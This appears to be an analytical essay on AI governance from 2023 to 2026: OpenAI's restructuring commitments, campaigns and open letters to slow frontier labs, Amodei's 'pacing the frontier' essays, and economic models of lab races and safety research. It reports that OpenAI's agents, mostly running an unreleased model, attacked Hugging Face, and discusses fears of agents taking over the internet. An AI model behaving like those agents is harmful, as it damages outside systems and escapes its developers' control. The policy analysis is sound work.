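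The attorneys general had legal authority over the charity, and PYMNTS reports that about $19 billion of investment depended on OpenAI finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that his lawyer later criticised the attorneys general for not blocking the deal. These pressures might well have led OpenAI to give up the December plan even without a campaign by safety groups.

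The campaigners had a better chance to influence the details, because the attorneys general negotiated for almost six more months. They obtained 20 commitments, which Not For Private Gain says address many, but far from all, of the concerns in its letter of 12 May. In Fortune (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and give safety priority. Neither office has said which terms came from outside groups. The Midas Project's report may have helped officials see why promises needed to be binding, but nobody has traced a particular term to it.

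The value of these commitments depends on whether the charity uses its power. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain found several weak points:

- Almost all the charity's directors also sit on the company's board.
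- Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year if two-thirds of shareholders vote for it.
- The charity receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

At the time of the deal, the safety committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. A real test of the committee's independence would be whether it stopped a model that OpenAI's managers wanted to release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 was not such a test, because the managers had their own reasons to hold the model back.

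Watching OpenAI also became harder for its critics. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man brought legal papers from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, in August 2025. Johnston was still its only employee, so responding would take time away from his watchdog work. The Midas Project has since grown enough to hire Woodhouse, who introduces his first video for it in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* But the attorneys general are better placed to check whether the safety committee does its job, since OpenAI's senior executives have to be available to meet them at least once a quarter.

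## Campaigns to slow the laboratories, from 2023 to 2026

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because the law gave them authority over its charity. No official has similar authority over the whole industry's pace, so groups that want every laboratory to slow down have had to persuade governments, the public or the laboratories themselves. Few safety organisations tried this before 2023. Within a single day in September 2026, the heads of four leading laboratories publicly supported a slower pace.

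### Why safety researchers avoided the subject

In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts complained that people who feared AI would destroy humanity were willing to spend many years on the very hard problem of building a safe superintelligence, but thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

Grace had discussed this with people for months and collected their reasons. Many feared that a slowdown would mainly hold back careful American companies, so reckless or foreign ones would build advanced AI first. Others thought the world could never coordinate, or that regulators knew too little about AI to write good rules. Safety researchers were also friendly with the people who built AI and didn't want to lose their goodwill. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, predicted that AI researchers would come to see the safety community as enemies and Luddites.

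Grace replied that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, even though countries never made an explicit agreement against it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Her examples are less reassuring about technologies with military value, since her list also includes nuclear weapons, which nine countries have.

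She also doubted that regulators need much expertise to slow something down, because obstructing an activity is easier than improving it. She is probably right, but clumsy rules could also slow safety research.

Grace answered the concern about offending AI researchers by citing a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, so many of them might welcome more caution. She also pointed out that people outside the safety community could campaign. If building AI would almost certainly kill its builder, a rival's decision to build it is no reason to build it too. When the danger is smaller, the best choice depends on the odds and on what rivals do.

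Grace leaned towards trying to slow AI, but mainly wanted people to think about it. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted having little evidence. Events in 2026 came close to testing her guess.

### How MIRI moved from secrecy to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its approach more than most safety organisations. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its staff described a new programme of technical research and a decision to share less of it by default. They feared that their ideas would reach OpenAI and speed up its work. Secrecy suited MIRI because it still hoped to make progress through its own research and could use the results without publishing them.

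MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI's staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would learn to control advanced AI in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Without that hope, a campaign would have made no sense, and MIRI might have closed instead.

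MIRI wanted an international halt, not restraint by a few companies. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If he was right, persuading only the most careful laboratories would gain little time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) therefore set the goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier development everywhere, and argued that nothing less would work.

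*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) mentions plans for a website, a book and an online reference work. It also promotes a proposal by one of Harlan's colleagues for a US-led alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. A year later, its co-author Nate Soares explained the danger of superintelligence on Tucker Carlson's show, which surprised the commentators in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

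Campaigning reveals no research methods, so it avoids the spillovers that worried MIRI in 2018. But an ambitious government that hears how powerful superintelligence could be may decide to build it first. MIRI answers that whoever builds it will die too, so its campaign depends on governments believing both claims.

### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute organised the best-known appeals of 2023 and 2025. Laboratory employees signed the third appeal, in 2026, which two outside non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

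| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research |
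| Who signed | Tens of thousands of people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, politicians and celebrities | More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies |
| Heads of leading laboratories | None | None | Anthropic's chief executive |
| What followed | No leading laboratory announced a pause | No ban, but members of Congress proposed one 11 months later | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request immediately |

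The 2023 letter had little visible effect on the companies. Musk announced his own laboratory, xAI, less than four months after signing it. The major companies, including Musk's, went on to spend tens of billions of dollars to avoid falling behind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* By late 2024, xAI was raising $6 billion to buy 100,000 chips.

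The 2025 statement called for stricter limits in the long run but looser ones at first, because a company could continue to train and sell its current models. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combined the two earlier demands. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had comprehensive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they acted after several scandals involving the laboratories' models, so the statement may have had little influence on the bill.

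In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI staff asked for much less. They wanted the tools to slow AI down, but did not ask for anyone to use them yet. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

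The statement's wording made it easy to sign. It avoided words such as "pause" and did not spell out the danger of extinction, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, wanted the laboratories to start designing the pacing mechanisms without waiting for the government.

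Support also varied by company. By one count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because they use employee numbers from LinkedIn. Half the signatures in the count came from Anthropic, the smallest of the three companies.

The statement is the clearest case of outside organisations helping laboratory staff to act together. An employee of one company would struggle to recruit supporters at its rivals, but a non-profit can approach staff at all of them. The request required almost nothing of the companies, however, so their endorsements are weak evidence of whether they would accept a slowdown.

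### Amodei's essay and the responses

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that the laboratories should improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind:

- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.
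- OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months, a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each laboratory would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

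Amodei still thought that the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant extent, so he compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models offered plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Christiano's view that time is worth more when dangerous systems are close, but it leaves out what governments could have done with more time in 2023, such as training inspectors or negotiating with China.

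Other laboratory heads responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct that evening. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) adds that Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and that Musk shared one of his own warnings from 2023.

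These were limited commitments. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but Musk promised nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators or influence the midterm elections.

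President Trump was hostile to regulation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he played down the wider worries about AI and argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Still, his administration arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and obtained the voluntary White House accord on outside auditors. The hotline is a modest move towards the international effort the employees had requested in July, but it gives neither country a way to slow development.

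### What had changed by December

Some laboratories did slow parts of their work. OpenAI had taken its two-week break from some training in August, before Amodei's essay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's behaviour and protect it from theft. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others.

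By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, according to thezvi's *AI #196* and *AI #197*. Outsiders can't easily tell from a release whether a company is training as fast as before. OpenAI suggested that companies track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as the model improves. In ModelTalk, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can really measure the frontier. If he is right, nobody could check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

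On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause as neither practical nor desirable and set out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Officials could block a model if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

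The waiting period is easy to understand but not very strict. If training and testing took no time, a 90-day wait would still allow about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

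Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, objected to approving models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell what a model might do later. They feared that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported most of the principles but asked who would judge the risk assessments and what would happen when a company failed.

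Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked the essay but not Anthropic's record. He said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's main ideas. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

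Grace's guess therefore looks half right. Several of the most important leaders said they were convinced, and a few delays of weeks followed, along with promises to let evaluators in. Stronger measures still depended on governments.

### Did outside organisations cause the shift?

Campaigners had asked for a slowdown for more than three years before the laboratory heads agreed. Amodei published his essay two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which he named as one of his reasons. OpenAI also cited the attack when it slowed its training in August. The attack changed the minds of people who already worried about AI, including thezvi, who had until then thought it premature to force the laboratories to slow down.

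Some of the shift had begun earlier. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that politics moved too slowly for AI. Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement the same month and later said that it pointed to the need for pacing tools. The employees' statement came out 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but it is about the automation of AI research and does not mention the attack. Its organisers may well have started before the news broke, since they had to collect over 1,100 signatures across rival companies. AI's growing role in AI research therefore explains the first signs of change better than the attack does.

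Commercial interest may also have helped. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that most business customers don't use the newest models. Companies preparing to sell shares can therefore save billions on training and earn more from the models they already have. New rules might hurt the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models that compete with theirs.

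This explanation fits Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, better than OpenAI, which Altman said would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A laboratory that slows down alone also risks losing customers to rivals, so the savings would be attractive mainly if everyone slowed down. Commercial interest may do more to explain what kind of regulation the companies support, and the best evidence for this is Bullock's account of the bill that Anthropic backed.

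Public anger gave the companies another reason to act. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules, with midterm elections less than two months away. But much of the anger was about data centres rather than the danger of losing control of AI. In ModelTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun gives Sanders more credit than anyone else for convincing the political left that the danger was real. She adds that safety groups had argued among themselves about whether to work with him or Carlson, and whether to build a mass movement at all. It is unclear how far those groups influenced Sanders.

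Outside organisations influenced the form of the response more than its timing. METR and Redwood investigated the attack, and Amodei relied on METR's report to describe how the agents behaved. He also named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted. Without such groups, the laboratories would probably have reacted anyway, but with fewer independent facts and without evaluators so well prepared to work in their offices. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement, which his essay links to.

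People's stated reasons are limited evidence of why they acted. A chief executive is unlikely to admit acting to raise his share price or please his critics. Campaigns can also change what people consider reasonable without anyone remembering where an idea came from. But Musk signed the 2023 letter and then built a frontier laboratory, so such changes may have little effect on behaviour.

Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose that the embedded evaluators required both an alarming incident and an organisation such as METR. Each could then be credited with the whole effect, for a total of 200%. A donor would learn more by asking what additional money would have changed. Even a small influence could be valuable. If outside groups raised the chance of Anthropic's six-week delay by ten percentage points, they account for about four days of it on average, the same as Christiano's estimate of how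 much he sped up AI. They would have delayed the frontier as a whole by less, because Anthropic's rivals kept working.

### Overhang and wasted time

The size of the overhang depends partly on how long a slowdown lasts. If the price of computing halves every year, a six-week delay lets the same budget buy about 8% more computing, which is too little to cause a dangerous jump. The Sanders–Casar pause could last for years if Congress failed to agree on rules, so it would create a much larger overhang unless it also limited new data centres. Amodei's plan lets training continue, which avoids most of the overhang but also slows AI less.

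Another objection is that the laboratories may be able to slow down only once, so they should wait until the extra time is most useful. Grace thought this was plausible, but she also saw value in early delays because public opinion and international politics can change a lot in a year. The employees' statement offers a way to avoid this disagreement, which is to spend years preparing the rules and methods for a slowdown and then use them when the danger is close.

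### Less careful developers

A strong objection to careful companies slowing down alone is that others may overtake them. Anthropic's six-week delay gave OpenAI and Google time to catch up or get further ahead, and Anthropic could not keep repeating such delays without losing its influence over the industry. Amodei says that being ahead helps Anthropic spread good practices, but admits that it also speeds up the field.

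A law that covers every laboratory would remove much of the problem within one country, and evaluators could check whether companies were obeying it. Without a law, companies that want to agree on a slower pace may face legal obstacles, which is why Amodei asks for government support. Yudkowsky's version of the objection is harder to answer, because he expects more companies and countries to become able to build dangerous AI as chips and methods spread. On his view, a national law gains a few years at most. That could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to reach the wider agreement that MIRI wants.

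### China

Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He thinks that if they slowed down more, Chinese developers would pull ahead and endanger national security. He would protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft of American models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people think. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. But Chinese companies learn from American ones, for example by training on the answers of American models (distillation). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13–14 months behind without this help. Chinese companies would therefore slow down to some extent if American ones did.

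Part of the estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly three months. If the American laboratories gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months of their lead, which is a large part of a seven-month lead but not all of it.

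ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would delay releases by six months without slowing research. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. But the rule would do little about accidents inside the laboratories. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released.

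The figures are uncertain, partly because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that others can copy by 90–99%. If those defences last, Chinese companies will fall further behind anyway, and delaying releases will make less difference. Chinese companies would also lose the advantage of following if they caught up, because they would then have to find the next improvements themselves, with much less computing power than their rivals.

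Grace replied more hopefully that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China can offer to slow down with it. She also noted that very different countries have adopted similar limits on technologies such as human cloning. In September 2026, Berkowitz found no sign that anyone in China was having second thoughts like those of the American executives. The new hotline would at least let the two governments warn each other about accidents, and such warnings might change minds in Beijing as the attack on Hugging Face did in California.

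## What models of the race say about outside safety work

Christiano's formula for spillovers treats the laboratories' plans as fixed. But a laboratory that thinks its models have become safer may train the next one sooner or release it with fewer checks. Suppose it releases any model whose risk of disaster it puts below 1%. A method that halves the risk of every model would let it release more capable ones, and the riskiest of those would still carry a risk of nearly 1%. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that safety research makes AI better at doing what people want, so companies deploy it more. If safety is harder to achieve than they think, some of the systems they believe to be safe will be dangerous.

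In 2026 economists published several models in which developers choose their own speed. The models show what could follow from their assumptions, but they contain almost no data on how laboratories have responded to safety research.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more capable firm goes above the threshold.

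A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither firm can profitably abandon on its own. In one, both firms always race at full speed. In another, they pace: if they start level at the threshold, both advance exactly as fast as safety does. When the danger above the threshold is a constant h per year, the conditions are simple:

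pacing is an equilibrium if h ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

racing is an equilibrium if h ≤ (1 − g) × α

Here α is how much a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits, and β is how much the same progress by its rival lowers them. If only one firm slows to the safe speed, it gives up (1 − g) × α of profit growth a year. If both slow down, each gives up less, because its rival's slower progress does less damage to its profits.

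Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and the danger is 8% a year, and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The table shows the value of each course to a firm, in years of its current profits.

| Safety speed (g) | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 5.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by staying safe. When g is 0.7, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race. A firm that expects its rival to race gains little by slowing down, because the rival soon takes the frontier above the threshold anyway.

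The racing equilibrium disappears at 0.9 only because the danger in this example jumps to 8% as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that rises steadily from zero as a firm moves further above the threshold. Suppose each year's worth of capability above the threshold adds three percentage points to the annual danger, and the other numbers stay the same. Of the two equilibria, only racing then exists when g is 0.5, and both exist when g is 0.9. Racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to one. If safety advances at 99% of full speed, a firm loses very little by pacing, but racing is not very dangerous either, because five years of it would put the firm only about 18 days' progress above the threshold.

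An outside organisation that can raise g, but can't set any firm's speed, still does good in this model. If the firms race for five years in the second example, the chance of disaster is about 17% when g is 0.5 and under 4% when g is 0.9. Faster safety progress may also make pacing possible, but each firm still needs a reason to believe that the other will hold back. If they do pace, any increase in g speeds up capabilities by the same amount. Someone who simply counted spillovers would treat this speed-up as a harm, although it adds no danger in the model.

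### Seeing what a rival is doing

Pacing also depends on how quickly each firm can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case where a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. With g at 0.7 and a constant danger of 8% a year, the firms in the first example can sustain pacing if the delay is no more than about 2.4 years. If the danger is 6.5%, the limit falls to about six months.

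Outside evaluators could therefore help even if they made no AI model safer. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an embedded evaluator that could reveal a firm's internal progress before deployment. This works only if rivals learn something from the evaluator's reports, so terms that let a laboratory remove information about its internal models could prevent it. This version of their model also assumes that AI poses no danger until a firm deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

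The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is also doubtful. Christiano and Amodei both expect stronger models to make safety research more productive. If they are right, g would depend partly on the firms' speed. Nobody has measured g or h for real laboratories, and real firms would also disagree about where the threshold was.

### When safer models make racing more attractive

Some safety work, perhaps including better containment of dangerous models, leaves the threshold where it is but makes a disaster above it less likely. In the first example with g at 0.7, cutting the danger from 8% to 5% a year raises the value of racing from 5.6 to 6.7 years of profits. Pacing is worth only 6.3 years, so it is no longer an equilibrium. The improvement could raise the annual danger from zero to 5% if the firms had been pacing, but would lower it from 8% to 5% if they were already racing.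 The second case seems closer to the present, because the laboratories have slowed only parts of their work.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories that divide their computing between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three hope to gain, so each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In the model, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set capability research at the level best for the three together would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

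A rule that made every laboratory devote 25% of its computing to safety, instead of 5%, would reduce the risk of the race only to 53.6%. If the laboratories kept their original speed, Gan's formulas would give about 46%. The difference suggests that the laboratories respond to the extra safety by racing harder, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. An organisation that improved safety methods would therefore still reduce the risk, but by less than if the laboratories kept their original speed.

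If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also expects the White House accord to leave the race as fast as before, because the accord requires audits but sets no limit on speed.

The 69 months should not be read as a forecast. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, which means about 2,900-fold growth over that period. But the formulas also imply that each laboratory would put less than 0.1% of its computing into capability research, and companies that did so little of it would probably buy fewer chips. Gan also assumes the strength of the contest, choosing a value that makes the racing laboratories spend half of their computing on capability research.

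*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and gave faster progress, but they increased a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind led participants to take more risks. This supports the assumption that competition matters, but people playing for small stakes may behave differently from a company's board. The players also bore the risk of their own setbacks, whereas a catastrophe caused by a laboratory would harm others too.

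### Inputs that look like findings

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) and its companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), use the same scenario to examine how much extra safety research and extra time are worth. A regulator directs a single laboratory from the point when AI fully automates software engineering until it surpasses the best human experts at almost everything. Several of the scenario's numbers could easily be mistaken for results.

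| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months at full speed | A judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | A judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| 40% chance if outside assessors judge the risk and the government caps it | A judgement by the AI Futures Project, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause at the start |
| 50% of computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers | Gan's assumption |
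| A month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger | Gan's calculation of what the 40% figure would require |

Gan started with the fall from 75% to 40% and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to produce it, so the fall is not evidence that a pause would work. The assumed computing shares have a little more support. Gan cites Anthropic figures showing that safety took about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026, although paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of its spending on computing.

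### The value of extra safety research

The most relevant case for an outside organisation is when safety research grows and capabilities advance on their original schedule. Gan considers a laboratory that takes computing from its customers to do more safety research, much of it early. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Cumulative danger roughly halves in both cases. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better.

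Outside groups can't move that much computing, but they might make safety research more productive. If they made it 10% more productive and the laboratories did not change speed, Gan's formulas would give a fall from 75% to about 70%, or from 25% to about 22%. Few outside groups could make all safety research 10% more productive, but the result shows how valuable a general improvement could be if the assumptions are right.

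Early research is worth more in this scenario because the knowledge protects every later model. That is a strong assumption, since a method for finding deception in today's models might not work on a model with a different design. Some of the benefit could therefore disappear as capabilities advance.

Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of computing before it knows how safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. In that case, measuring that effect for different kinds of safety work would help the regulator decide how much to require.

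### The value of an extra month

In Gan's second companion paper, a month's pause has a benefit and a cost:

danger avoided = m × A − w

A is the total danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. Danger is measured cumulatively, and a value of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, m is about 0.086 and w is about 0.002, so a month avoids about 0.117 of danger (A × m − w).

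Racing leaves less time for safety research before each new level of capability arrives. At full speed, the laboratory gets halfway up the capability scale after about 15 months of safety research. If it pauses for a year first and then follows the same path, it reaches that point after about 27 months of research.

But if safety research continues at its usual share, pausing for an extra month starts to do net harm at about month 16 of the 18. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little danger remains that new knowledge could prevent.

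If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk at any stage. In one of Gan's examples, minimum shares of computing for safety and customers stretch the 18 months to 30. This raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. An early pause can still help in this case, because growing computing power lets the laboratory pass through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This overhang reduces the danger here only because Gan assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one.

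Gan also tests a version of Christiano's idea that later time is worth more. If a 12-month pause moves the capability researchers' computing to safety, the best time for it is the start. That remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time moves only to month 2. If both are true, it moves to month 9, and waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by a further three percentage points.

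### Why the productivity of safety research matters

The formula also shows why it is hard to promise both safety and a short delay. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the danger below about 5% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would pose about 57 times the permitted danger. At the assumed productivity, a laboratory that put all its computing into safety would need at least 17 of its 30 months to learn enough. At half that productivity it would need at least 34 months, so the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

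Better evidence could help even before safety research improved. Gan calculates that a regulator could keep both promises if it could rule out a productivity below 69% of the assumed value. Under this policy, customers would lose 13% of the value of their services over five years, or 4.1% if the regulator could rule out any productivity below the full assumed value.

An outside organisation could try to supply this evidence by testing how much a safety method reduces harmful behaviour, then checking whether it still works on stronger models. Nobody has yet measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A method that halves the rate of cheating in a test won't necessarily halve the chance of losing control of AI.

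### When waiting teaches something

Time can also be valuable because it reveals whether a technology is safe. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. Developers learn by doing when they build or deploy a technology on a larger scale, and by waiting when more evidence emerges about it at its present scale.

Suppose an irreversible technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing harm worth 300. Launching it now is worth 20 on average. If a year's delay reduced any benefits by a tenth but revealed whether the technology was safe, society could choose to launch it only in the safe case, which makes waiting worth 72 on average. If society learned nothing during the year, launching at the end of it would be worth only 12, less than launching now. This could happen if the harm showed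 up only after a large deployment.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a technology can advance in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that this limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. A company may go more slowly than the limit because it has private evidence of danger or wants to wait for more evidence, and the regulator can benefit from that caution without seeing what the company has found.

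For an outside organisation, this is an argument for research that learns as much as possible from existing models. METR's tests can do this without making the models more capable, and so can studies of models' inner workings. The findings must also be able to change the limit or the company's own decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that delay can give people time to build protections, and they assume harms become harder to reduce as a technology grows.

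The model has one company and a regulator that can enforce its limit, so it is little use for understanding a race without rules. It also includes no estimate of how much people learn about AI by waiting. The years since GPT-4 are hard to use as evidence of this because researchers had more time and stronger models at once.

### When only careful laboratories adopt the methods

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research could make matters worse by slowing the wrong laboratories. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

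- Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Careful laboratories advance more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without much more advocacy and policy work, careful laboratories will adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones.

If researchers show that another safeguard is necessary, only the careful laboratories add it, which puts them further behind. Investors then favour their less careful rivals, and AI that helps build its successors widens the gap. The leading laboratory is therefore likely to be more reckless than it would have been without the research.

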